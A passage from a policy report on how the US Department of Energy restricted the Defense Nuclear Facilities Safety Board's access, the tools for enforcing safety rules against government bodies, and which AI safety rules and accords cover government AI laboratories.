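Congress sided with the Board in December 2019. It replaced "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access", regardless of a facility's hazard category, and confirmed that the Board's mission included workers. It made clear that DOE could refuse access only to people who lacked clearance or did not need the access. It also barred the Board from publishing protected information about DOE's internal deliberations, which implied that the Board could receive such information. Both the Board and DOE had to report to Congress every six months on refusals of written requests.

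DOE replaced the order with Order 140.1A in June 2020. That October, GAO concluded that the original order had conflicted with the law even before Congress amended it. DOE disputed this, but GAO found that DOE had not explained why it was abandoning its long-standing practice.

GAO also found that the order had confused people at the sites. Contractors at Los Alamos, Savannah River and Pantex had been unsure whether they could talk to the Board's inspectors without a federal official present. In January 2020, some 20 months after DOE issued the order, one contractor's liaison with the Board at Hanford had only recently heard of it. DOE nevertheless rejected GAO's advice to improve its training on the new version of the order.

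The amendment also left unclear how far the Secretary could go in refusing information to people who did not "need" it. Some DOE and NNSA lawyers suggested to GAO that this power went beyond the usual need-to-know test. The Board thought DOE could use it only to refuse individuals, not the Board as a whole. GAO recommended a written agreement to settle the point, and Congress later directed DOE and the Board to make one. They signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022 and a supplement that June, which covered matters such as meetings, schedules and access to site databases.

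### The 2026 memo

The agreement lasted less than four years. From October 2025, NNSA left unanswered a growing number of requests from the staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Board told Congress about the delays in January 2026, though DOE had not yet formally refused anything. NNSA then began withdrawing access that the Board's staff had held for years.

On 10 March two senior officials, James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of DOE's clean-up office, sent a memo to the managers of DOE's field offices. If staff thought a request might exceed the Board's authority, or were unsure, they were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters and its lawyers. McConnell and Sosson also told them not to share draft standards or other deliberative material.

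The two officials argued that DOE must cooperate with the Board, but only within the limits Congress had set. The Board advises on defence nuclear facilities, so it has no authority over other buildings on a site, and Congress excluded the safety of the weapons from its functions. The officials interpreted the Board's power to review standards as covering only those currently in force. They also wanted to keep advice to the President and the Secretary private, and said field offices had complained that the Board's staff asked for too much. Their position has some merit, because if the Board alone decides what it needs, it can also set the limits of its own authority.

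Patricia Lee, the Board's only remaining member, set out its objections in a letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright on 29 April (DNFSB, 2026). She pointed out that the memo omitted the sentence following the clause that excludes weapons safety. Under that sentence, the Board "shall have access to any information on atomic weapons" that it needs for its work. The Board oversees the people who dismantle warheads, although it does not review warhead designs. Lee also noted that Congress had amended the law after DOE took the same position on drafts in 2018, and that DOE had accepted the Board's right to drafts in Order 140.1A and the 2022 agreement.

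The Board has a much stronger legal argument than NNSA on drafts. Jurisdiction is a closer question, because some activities at a weapons site are outside the Board's authority. But when NNSA blacks out the parts of a report it considers irrelevant, the Board cannot check that judgement. A passage about a non-nuclear building, for example, might mention a fault in a power supply shared with a nuclear facility.

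### What the Board lost

Lee's letter listed twelve requests that DOE had not met or forms of access that it had withdrawn.

| What the Board's staff wanted | Position on 29 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Draft plan to improve production of plutonium cores | NNSA had not supplied it, six months after the Board's deadline |
| List of regulations that DOE might let expire | DOE had not supplied it |
| Draft changes to Part 835, the radiation protection rule | DOE had not supplied them |
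| The Secretary's memo on ending ALARA | DOE had not supplied it |
| Report of a 120-day study of plutonium core production | DOE had finished it but not supplied it |
| NNSA's regular safety call with its sites | NNSA had withdrawn access and sent only the slides |
| Review of electrical testers at Pantex | NNSA had taken part twice, then paused |
| Safety, operations and start-up reports from Nevada | NNSA had stopped sending them, then sent redacted copies |
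| Nevada site databases | NNSA had cut off access |
| Nevada meetings on safety analyses | NNSA had withdrawn access |
| Schedule of Nevada safety analyses | NNSA had withdrawn it, then sent a redacted copy |
| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 plant | NNSA had withdrawn them and refused to restore access |

The Nevada site, where the underground plutonium experiments take place, accounts for four of the twelve. It was not among the five sites where the Board had resident inspectors in 2020. Reports, databases and video meetings matter most at a site like this, because no inspector is there every day to notice what is missing from them.

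The clearest direct effect on safety work was at Pantex. Workers there use electrical testers on warheads, and a stray current could be dangerous. The testers also confirm that some of a weapon's safety components work. The Board's staff were reviewing the testers, and had asked for 33 documents and held two sessions with NNSA and its laboratories. On 11 March, the day after the memo's date, NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction. It had not answered by July.

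Wright did not reply to Lee's letter by her deadline of 30 May. On 10 July the DNFSB (2026) reported to Congress that DOE had explicitly refused eight requests in six months. The Board called its access problems the most significant in its history. Four of the refusals were already on the April list. The new ones covered meetings about ageing infrastructure, which the Board's staff had attended for a decade, and the meetings and schedules of a council that plans the Nevada experiments.

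The other new refusal is the hardest to defend. NNSA had approved permanent exemptions for two Pantex facilities from the federal rule that requires a documented safety analysis. The Board asked for the technical reviews behind the exemptions, and NNSA replied that they were "intended strictly for internal purposes". NNSA had already made these decisions, so withholding the reviews no longer protected an unfinished debate.

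The Board also reported requests that DOE had neither met nor refused, which it called "constructive denials". Two of them became pointless before DOE answered. In May, DOE published a rule that added expiry dates to several regulations, while the Board was still waiting for the list of candidate regulations. NNSA went ahead at the underground laboratory in Nevada before the Board's staff could discuss their concerns about its fire protection.

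### A Board with one member

The Board needs three of its five members for a quorum, which it has lacked since January 2025. Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* reported that Lee was the only member left by July 2026. An administration can weaken the Board by leaving seats empty. A campaign article reproduced in nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026) blamed both the Biden and Trump administrations for the vacancies.

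Without a quorum, the Board cannot issue formal recommendations, and it may no longer be able to use its subpoena power in practice. DNFSB's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) describes the agency's legal powers as belonging to the five-member Board, so DOE could challenge a subpoena from a single member.

Much of the routine work continues, because the Board had delegated some of the chair's powers and had delegated some of its own functions to its staff. Inspectors still visit sites and publish reports, and Lee can still write to the Secretary and Congress. Some DOE officials said the department had not answered some requests because the Board lacked a quorum. Lee replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. The law does not list a missing quorum as a reason for refusing access, but it refers to what "the Board considers necessary", so DOE can argue about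 who can make that judgement.

The dispute was still going on 23 November, when Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

### Safeguards and their limits

Letting the inspector define what access is necessary gave the Board a strong legal case in both disputes. It helped persuade GAO that Order 140.1 was unlawful, but it did not stop two officials from issuing similar instructions six years after Congress had rejected them. The law has no quick way to settle a disagreement. An arbiter with a security clearance and a deadline, such as a judge or a senior official outside DOE, could have decided within weeks whether the Pantex testers were in the Board's jurisdiction. The arbiter could also protect DOE from requests that did go too far.

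Requiring every refusal to be in writing, with a reason and the Secretary's signature, would have helped most with the unanswered requests. Secretary Wright would have had to explain why the Board could not see a finished study of plutonium production. The rule would work only if a request left unanswered for a set time counted as either refused or granted. It would not have prevented the eight explicit refusals, although Wright might have been less willing than a field office to sign some of them.

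Reports to the legislature have had mixed results. In February 2020 the Board's first report under the new law cited the closed meetings at Pantex, and NNSA reopened them that April, after a further complaint from the Board. The July 2026 report had not led to full access being restored by late November. Six months is also too long between reports to Congress. NNSA stopped sending the Nevada reports in January, but the Board did not formally report this to Congress until July, by which time DOE had changed some of its regulations.

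DOE has little reason to fear that sharing protected drafts will make them public, because the Board is not allowed to publish them. This ban would not reassure an engineer who speaks less openly when an inspector is listening, so the silent-observer arrangement at Pantex is a useful addition. The ban also does not help when DOE says that a subject is outside the inspector's authority.

None of these measures would have filled the Board's empty seats. Congress could let the remaining members issue recommendations once a vacancy has lasted a fixed period, so that an administration would gain less by not nominating anyone. Under that rule, Lee could have turned her letter of 29 April into a recommendation that Wright had to accept or reject in public.

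## Enforcing safety rules against a government body

When an inspector finds a danger at a weapons plant, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can only advise that it be fixed. Even a regulator with full legal powers finds it hard to punish another part of the same government, because any fine would be paid with public money. It may also be unable to go to court, because the US Justice Department has long held that one executive agency cannot sue another when both answer to the President. Closing the site could halt a national programme, which is partly why Judge Taylor issued no injunction against Y-12 in 1984.

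### Whether government can regulate itself

In their 1977 essay *Can the government regulate itself?*, now in the archive of National Affairs, the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal examined what happens when one agency can reach its goal only by changing how another behaves. A public agency has allies in the legislature, the courts and interest groups, so when a regulator challenges it, the agency or its allies can seek an exemption with little effort and a good chance of success. Wilson and Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". People who wanted more regulation might therefore have to leave operations to private companies.

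The usual example is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company. It wanted to build the Tellico Dam despite two environmental laws, and after losing a series of administrative and court battles, it got Congress to exempt the dam, which a private company would have found much harder.

For decades the evidence consisted almost entirely of case studies like this one. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private operators on a large scale. They expected public managers to break the rules more often because they find it harder to comply and face weaker consequences for violations. A company can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay for it. The company also faces pressure from competitors and shareholders. A regulator has less reason to penalise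 an agency that might get the penalty overturned.

They tested this on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act between 2000 and 2011, and on 4,277 large water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act between 2010 and 2013. Governments owned about 11 per cent of the power plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and 89 per cent of the utilities. The statistical models accounted for factors such as state, year, size, past violations and local poverty.

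| Outcome | Publicly owned facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act in a year | About 9 per cent more likely |
| A serious breach of the Clean Air Act | About 20 per cent more likely |
| Unsafe or improperly treated drinking water | 14 per cent more violations |
| Failure to test water or report the results | 29 per cent more violations |
| Any sanction after a Clean Air Act breach | Almost no difference |
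| A fine after a Clean Air Act breach | About 20 per cent less likely |
| Formal action after a drinking water violation | 3 percentage points less likely, but the result could be chance |

The water-testing result is the most persuasive, because any utility can take a sample on time, even if its river is too dirty to clean easily. The air pollution differences are smaller than they look. About 11 per cent of the plants and hospitals were in breach in a typical year, and public ownership raised that figure by about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, the difference was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of water utilities, by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, concluded that ownership made little difference, but Konisky and Teodoro thought its results broadly matched theirs after allowing for the different methods. Konisky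 warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

The study provides little direct evidence about weapons programmes. Only 64 of the 532 public power plants and hospitals it covered were federal, and most of the rest belonged to local governments. The theory suggests that a secret programme would be even harder to regulate, because it has powerful allies and no competitor that could replace it. Secrecy would also hide violations, so a clean record would be weaker evidence of compliance. However, companies run most American weapons sites and can lose their contracts. The study supports the view that regulators are softer on public bodies, but its percentages can't be used to predict compliance at a plutonium plant.

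### Fines and indemnity

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US government indemnifies its weapons contractors against claims from a nuclear accident. If a contractor carelessly releases plutonium and the neighbours sue, the Department of Energy pays the damages, up to a limit set by Congress. Few companies would take the work without this protection, but it removes one of the main financial reasons to be careful.

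In 1988 Congress renewed the scheme and tried to restore some of that incentive. The Department of Energy's *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* explains that the Price-Anderson Amendments Act let DOE fine the contractors it indemnifies, and their subcontractors and suppliers, for breaking its nuclear safety rules. According to the department's *What is the Price-Anderson Amendments Act?*, the maximum fine by 2004 was $110,000 a day for each violation. Federal contracting rules generally stop a company from charging a fine back to the government, unless it broke the law by following the contract or an official's written instructions.

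But the same Act exempted seven institutions by name. One was the University of California, which ran Los Alamos and Livermore, so DOE could not collect fines from the two laboratories that design the nuclear parts of American warheads. DOE still issued notices and calculated penalties for exempt institutions, then waived the money. GAO's *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program* (1999) found that exempt contractors had not paid about $605,000 of the $1.8 million in penalties assessed by then. The Department of Energy's *2000 Annual Report, Price-Anderson Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program* and its successors for 2001, 2002 and 2003 show that DOE imposed about $4.9 million in penalties over those four years and waived about $1.8 million of it, including 61 per cent of the 2001 total.

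Supporters of the exemption argued that a university working for little or no profit had nothing to pay a fine with. In March 1999 DOE asked Congress to keep the exemption and extend it to all non-profit contractors. GAO thought the exemption might no longer be needed. Congress ended it in the Energy Policy Act of 2005 but capped a non-profit contractor's penalties at its annual fees under the contract. The change applied only to contracts signed after the Act, so exempt contractors kept the exemption until their existing contracts ended.

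The fines are small next to contracts worth billions of dollars. In 2000 DOE fined Westinghouse, which ran the Savannah River Site, $220,000 over a radioactive release. The company had failed to check some welds properly, follow procedures, or fix safety problems it had known about since a worker received too high a dose in 1996. The public notice of violation probably hurt a company of that size more than the fine did.

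The Department of Energy (DOE) encourages contractors to report their own violations. *10 C.F.R. Subpart G* lists prompt reporting and correction among the behaviours that DOE's enforcement policy is meant to reward. Contractors reported 224 nuclear safety problems in 2003, and DOE's enforcement office could not have found them all itself. The weakness is that contractors can report only the problems they recognise.

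The process is also slow. On 8 May 2024, plutonium-238 was found outside a sealed radioactive source at Los Alamos, and people were contaminated. Triad's entry in the Department of Energy (DOE) reporting system dates from that November (DOE, 2026). DOE announced an investigation in August 2025 (*Notice of Intent to Investigate, Triad National Security, LLC*, 2025). On 29 July 2026, more than two years after the event, it sent an enforcement letter, which carries no fine. The letter concerned weaknesses in how the laboratory excluded sealed sources when calculating how hazardous a building was (DOE, *Enforcement Letter, Triad National Security, LLC*).

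The Department of Energy (DOE)'s *Final Notice of Violation, Mid-America Conversion Services, LLC* (2026), dated 15 January 2026, covers safety deficiencies between 2019 and 2022. DOE also announced that it had opened an investigation in September 2025 into a series of contamination events since August 2023 in the part of Los Alamos that contains PF-4.

### Prosecution at Rocky Flats

On 6 June 1989 dozens of FBI and EPA agents raided Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made plutonium cores for warheads. They suspected Rockwell International, the contractor, of illegally storing and dumping hazardous waste. To get past the armed guards, the FBI had arranged a meeting with plant officials on the pretext of discussing a terrorist threat.

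In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million. It was then by far the largest fine for hazardous waste offences in the United States, and Rockwell had to pay it from its own funds. But DOE had paid the company more than that in bonuses for running the plant, rewarding production while the company was breaking the law.

No individual faced charges. The grand jury, which had heard evidence for more than two years, wanted to indict employees of both Rockwell and DOE, but the prosecutors refused. One reason they gave was that DOE's own culture had encouraged the violations. This may have been fair to the individuals, since a manager whose customer tells him that waste law doesn't apply is less to blame than one who hides the waste. But it also meant that DOE's part in the crimes made punishment less likely. The grand jurors wrote their own report,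 and a judge released only an edited version.

The raid did affect production, though not through the courts. By the time Rockwell gave up the contract at the end of 1989, DOE had suspended plutonium work over safety problems, and that work never resumed. The end of the Cold War had removed much of the need for new warheads, so the case does not show how the government would have treated a criminal contractor whose product it still urgently wanted.

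### Suspension at Fort Detrick

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, studies microbes that an enemy could use as weapons, including those that cause Ebola, anthrax and plague. Any American laboratory that holds these organisms must register with the federal government, even if it belongs to the Army. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian health agency, inspects such laboratories and can suspend their registration.

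In July 2019, after an inspection in June, the CDC ordered the institute to stop work with these organisms. The problems had begun in May 2018, when a flood damaged the steam plant that sterilised the laboratories' waste water. The institute switched to a chemical system that was harder to operate and developed leaks and mechanical faults. Inspectors also found that staff had not followed some safety procedures and that the institute had not regularly recertified workers in its high-containment laboratories. One person had repeatedly stepped partway into a room without the required breathing protection while colleagues were working with an infected monkey.

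The Army said nothing dangerous had escaped from the institute. The public learned of the suspension only in August, and the CDC declined to give details, citing national security.

The institute retrained its staff and worked on the waste-water system. The CDC allowed some work to resume in November 2019, and the institute returned to full operation at the end of March 2020, more than eight months after the order. By then the Covid-19 pandemic had given the government a strong reason to want the laboratories open. The staged return suggests the CDC was checking the repairs, but outsiders cannot tell how much the emergency affected its final decision.

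The suspension worked because the institute needed the CDC's permission to operate. The CDC did not have to sue the Army or prove a crime, and the Army could not avoid the order by paying a fine. The CDC could also let the institute reopen in stages, which made the order easier to maintain than a total shutdown. But the institute mainly did research, and other laboratories could do some of its work. A regulator that closed the country's only source of plutonium cores would face much more pressure.

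DOE can suspend its own contractors' work too. In 2023 it stopped work by the company cleaning up old waste at Los Alamos after a widespread breakdown in staff training, which delayed waste disposal and clean-up by 90 days, according to GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026). This is useful evidence that self-regulation can stop unsafe work, but it doesn't show that DOE would accept a similar delay to weapons work, because no warhead depended on the clean-up.

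### Crown censure

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) cannot prosecute Britain's Ministry of Defence, which has Crown immunity, so it uses Crown censure instead, which carries no fine. HSE first decides whether its evidence would have given a realistic prospect of convicting an ordinary employer. If so, it presents the evidence to senior ministry officials at a meeting and formally records that the ministry would have faced prosecution without its immunity.

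In July 2013 three Army reservists, Craig Roberts, Edward Maher and James Dunsby, collapsed on a special forces selection march in the Brecon Beacons in Wales and died. It was one of the hottest days of the year. HSE found that the ministry had failed to plan for or manage the risk of heat illness, and censured it early in 2016.

That July another soldier, Corporal Joshua Hoole, died after collapsing in the heat on a fitness test in the same hills. A coroner later found that the Army had not followed its own guidance on heat. HSE had already imposed its strongest available sanction on the ministry over the same danger there, but the people running the test had not learned from it. One death cannot show that censure never works, because nobody counts the exercises that more careful officers call off.

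Censure depends on publicity, so it is poorly suited to secret work. HSE can shame the ministry over a training march because newspapers can report how the soldiers died. If the failure involved a classified part of a warhead, few people outside the ministry could judge how serious it was.

### Clean-up agreements with American states

American states have been more successful at making DOE accept outside deadlines. DOE's sites contain decades of buried and leaking waste, and many states have negotiated binding agreements on when DOE will deal with it. Congress waived federal immunity in 1992, so states can fine DOE for hazardous waste violations.

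Idaho's agreement with DOE, which a federal court approved in 1995, has an unusually effective sanction. If DOE missed its clean-up deadlines, Idaho could refuse the used nuclear fuel that DOE wanted to keep bringing into the state. DOE failed to treat 900,000 gallons of liquid radioactive waste by the end of 2012. Idaho then blocked small shipments of commercial fuel that the Idaho National Laboratory wanted for research, and kept blocking them until the two sides made a new deal in 2019. The Navy's shipments of used reactor fuel continued, so Idaho put pressure on DOE without interfering with the fleet. Despite that pressure, the waste plant did not start treating the liquid until 2023.

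New Mexico has relied more on fines. In February 2026 the New Mexico Environment Department (2026) fined DOE $6,026,124 over hazardous waste violations and a 2024 agreement about chromium in the groundwater at Los Alamos. A further $9.78 million for groundwater violations brought the total to about $16 million, according to ENR's *New Mexico Fines DOE Los Alamos Nuclear Complex $16M*. The state said the chromium had spread under San Ildefonso Pueblo land, which belongs to a Native American community next to the laboratory. A Los Alamos official had responded to that finding by calling for more testing.

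The state also challenged DOE's plan to delay cleaning up an 11-acre landfill of toxic and radioactive waste. It wanted DOE to dig up the waste and send it to a deep repository, and accused the department of choosing a cheaper solution. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Administrative Compliance Order* (2026) names DOE, NNSA and two contractors, including Triad. Naming the companies matters because DOE's share of any penalty comes from taxpayers, and possibly from the clean-up budget.

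### Which tools work under pressure

| Tool | Who bears the cost | Speed in these cases | If the work is urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on a contractor | The company | Years | Work continues, so there is little reason to block the fine |
| Prosecution of a contractor | The company, and individuals if prosecutors charge them | Almost three years from raid to plea | Another contractor can take over, but prosecutors may hesitate |
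| Suspension | The programme and whoever needs its results | Weeks after the inspection | The government has the most reason to resist |
| Crown censure | Officials' reputations | More than two years after the deaths | Work continues |
| State agreement | Taxpayers, and contractors if the state can reach them | Deadlines spread over decades | The President can suspend waste rules for a year at a time |

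Suspension is the only one of these tools that reliably removes a danger before somebody gets hurt. Fines, prosecution and censure usually come years later, when the responsible managers may have moved on. But suspension is also the tool a government is most likely to override, and a regulator that knows this may hesitate to use it.

Two measures can make the power to stop work more usable. A regulator can stop one process or building instead of a whole site, as Idaho did with fuel shipments. The CDC applied the same idea to reopening when it let Fort Detrick resume work in stages. The law can also let a named minister override the regulator for a limited time, on the model of the presidential exemption from the waste rules.

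Fines make more sense for less urgent problems, provided that somebody with control over the work pays them. DOE could also make more use of its contracts. Contractors earn fees for good performance, so DOE can reduce those fees for poor safety without waiting for an investigation. This can go wrong, as it did at Rocky Flats, when the fee mostly rewards production and so gives the company a financial reason to take risks.

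### Fewer people to do the enforcing

All of these tools depend on people who notice violations, and DOE has been losing them. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) found that the federal staff of DOE's clean-up office fell from 1,272 to 856 between the 2023 and 2025 financial years, leaving 45 per cent of its required positions vacant. In 2025, 409 people left, about three-quarters of them under the Trump administration's paid resignation programme.

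Facility representatives, the officials who watch contractors' work on site, are among the hardest to replace. In May 2026, Government Executive's *Nuclear waste oversight at risk as staffing vacancies mount, watchdog warns* reported that 44 per cent of these posts were empty and that Los Alamos had one representative left. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Pushed Out Nearly Half of Its Nuclear Waste Cleanup* reported that all four posts were vacant at Carlsbad, New Mexico, home of the country's deep repository for weapons programme waste, as was a related post for a facility director. Hanford's federal staff fell from 305 to 209 in a year. *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* (Cary, 2026) reported that some project directors there need up to ten years to qualify fully.

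The weapons side has lost a smaller share. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026, found that NNSA's federal workforce had fallen by 236, or 11.9 per cent, from its peak of 1,991 early in the 2025 financial year. The remaining staff oversee about 70,000 contractor employees, or roughly 40 each, during NNSA's busiest period since the Cold War. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* that the cuts had already reduced oversight of nuclear material security.

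DOE says its clean-up office "remains fully equipped" with the expertise it needs, and officials told GAO that vacancies had not yet stopped any work. That is limited reassurance, because a vacant inspector post is more likely to let unsafe work continue than to stop it. In 2024, before the latest cuts, GAO reported that the office's own documents linked staff shortages to missed safety inspections, fires and radiation leaks, according to Government Executive (2024). The office plans to hire about 174 people in the 2026 financial year, but some will transfer from elsewhere in DOE and many will need at least a year of training.

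With fewer inspectors, DOE must rely more on contractors to check themselves. GAO examined this system at three clean-up sites in August 2026. At Hanford, a review found that the contractor had improperly closed and poorly documented nearly 40 per cent of a sample of its most significant problems. DOE's field office there had still rated the contractor's system "effective", without defining the word. A wider DOE review of about 4,000 problems at nine sites found that contractors had mishandled a quarter. Four contractors had labelled hundreds of breaches of nuclear safety requirements as optional improvements or suggestions. As a result, some went uncorrected and DOE's enforcement office had less reason to look at them.

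## Which AI safety rules apply to government AI laboratories today

Most AI safety rules bind companies that train models or agencies that use them, so they largely don't cover a government laboratory that trains its own model in secret. Private developers are lightly regulated too, and the United States has no federal licensing system for advanced AI. An exemption from civilian rules therefore removes fewer requirements for a government AI laboratory than for a plutonium plant.

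### What governments do with advanced AI

The Department of Energy (DOE) leads the Genesis Mission, which aims to double American scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The mission brings DOE's 17 national laboratories together with companies and universities. DOE's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that will connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets, and lists national security among its purposes. In July 2026 DOE announced more than $800 million in commitments from its partners. The November 2025 executive order that launched the mission also calls for foundation models (general models that users can adapt to many tasks) for particular sciences.

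Three of the 17 laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, belong to NNSA and design nuclear weapons. In 2025 Los Alamos installed OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer and moved the machine to a classified network that all three can use. The armed forces also run AI companies' models on secret systems. Anthropic's Claude was the first, according to *Anthropic says the Pentagon's supply chain risk label* (Gold, 2026), and OpenAI announced a similar deal in February 2026.

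The risks depend on whether a laboratory trains a model, modifies one or just uses one. If it trains a model from scratch, nobody else has tested the result. If it takes a company's model and trains it further on weapons data, the company's tests no longer describe the model fully, because the extra training can weaken safeguards and add dangerous knowledge. A laboratory that only uses a model can rely more on the company's tests, but it still decides what the model can control, and the same model is much more dangerous with access to a network than when it only summarises reports.

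Laws on advanced AI mostly apply to whoever trains a model, while government directives mostly cover how it is used. A government laboratory that secretly modifies a company's model can therefore be subject to neither.

### The European exclusion

The EU's AI Act defines a "provider" of an AI system or model to include public authorities and agencies, so a state laboratory that offers a model for civil use has the same kinds of duties as a company. Each member state decides how far regulators can fine its public bodies.

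Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems that are marketed, put into service or used, with or without modification, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, so it covers private contractors too. Under the same Article, the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security.

The word "exclusively" limits the Act's military exclusion. Under the Act's introductory text, a system with both military and civil purposes is covered, and so is a military system that somebody later uses for civil work, even temporarily. A company that sells a model to the public must still meet the Act's requirements for that model after selling a copy to a defence ministry. Separate exclusions cover models developed solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches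 the market.

Unlike the yearly presidential exemptions in American waste law, Article 2(3) has no expiry date, and nobody has to sign a certificate or tell a legislature to rely on it. A defence ministry can therefore decide for itself that a system is exclusively military, and a civil regulator may never learn that the system exists.

### California and New York

California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these laws with one in Illinois and describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. FPF's *Frontier AI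 Goes Federal* explains that in California and New York, a developer's revenue helps determine whether it counts as large. This test suits companies better than government agencies, which are funded by appropriations.

Neither state can regulate a DOE laboratory directly. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), a case about a DOE uranium plant in Ohio, the US Supreme Court said that the Constitution shields federal facilities from direct state regulation unless Congress clearly authorises it, even when a private contractor runs the facility. Congress has given that authorisation for hazardous waste, but not for AI models.

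Contractors that train their own models can be subject to state law. OpenAI, for example, has to follow California's law for the models it sells, including those it also sells to the government. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so a company's safety framework need not cover dangers from that activity.

### Rules inside the American government

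The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers how agencies buy AI.

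Neither memorandum applies to AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence, military command and weapons systems, as well as systems that handle classified information. A model used on Venado to help design warheads therefore does not need an impact assessment, although an AI tool in a DOE personnel office might.

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued separate rules for AI in national security. Its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* prohibited some uses. For example, agencies could not remove human control over steps critical to a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. Other high-impact uses required testing and risk assessments. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework and told officials to review policies made under it. The revocation did not by itself cancel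 the framework, but the framework's status has been uncertain since. Even before the revocation, it relied on each agency to check its own compliance, and it mainly covered the use of AI rather than its development.

The Defense Department has an older rule for weapons, Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them, though the Deputy Secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need. The directive excludes cyber weapons and anything that is not a weapon system, so it does not cover training a general model that somebody might later put in a drone. Like a DOE order, it is an internal directive that the department can rewrite.

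DOE does not appear to have issued an order requiring a safety case before a laboratory trains or modifies an advanced model. Its worker safety regulation, Part 851, protects workers such as electricians in the computer hall, and secrecy law covers any weapons data in the model, but neither deals with how the model might behave. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board could question a nuclear safety analysis that staff wrote with AI, but it has no authority over the model. The safety software requirements that DOE dropped in 2024 might have applied to an AI tool for calculating accident doses.

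### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order told several departments to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

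Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. IAPS, an AI policy institute, noted that the order does not specify which factors will determine whether a model is covered or how much of this the public will learn.

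The order is about working with the private sector and does not mention models that the government develops. It would not stop a DOE laboratory from asking the NSA to test one, and the process could suit a secret model because the testers already have clearances. However, the tests measure only cyber capabilities, so a model could pass and still give dangerous help with biology or evade its operators' control. The NSA would also have a conflict of interest in judging a model that its own department wanted to use.

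### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for all AI.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of protection that each company promised: internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the other three. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in unintended ways.

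The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, set out the new deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX:

| By the end of | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor and announced a dated plan for technical controls |
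| January 2027 | Adopted basic standards for the controls and, if possible, had independent directors meet to check its progress |

The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, and the commitments remain voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

No government laboratory signed the accord. Its text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), refers to what "every company" should do. A DOE laboratory that uses a signatory's model may benefit from the company's checks, but an auditor who examines OpenAI's controls will not necessarily see what Los Alamos does with the model.

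The task force could still consider government models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the task force will coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027, within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. But its chairman, the Director of National Intelligence, and one of its vice chairs, senior Pentagon official Emil Michael, both represent organisations that want to use advanced AI.

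### The proposals in Congress

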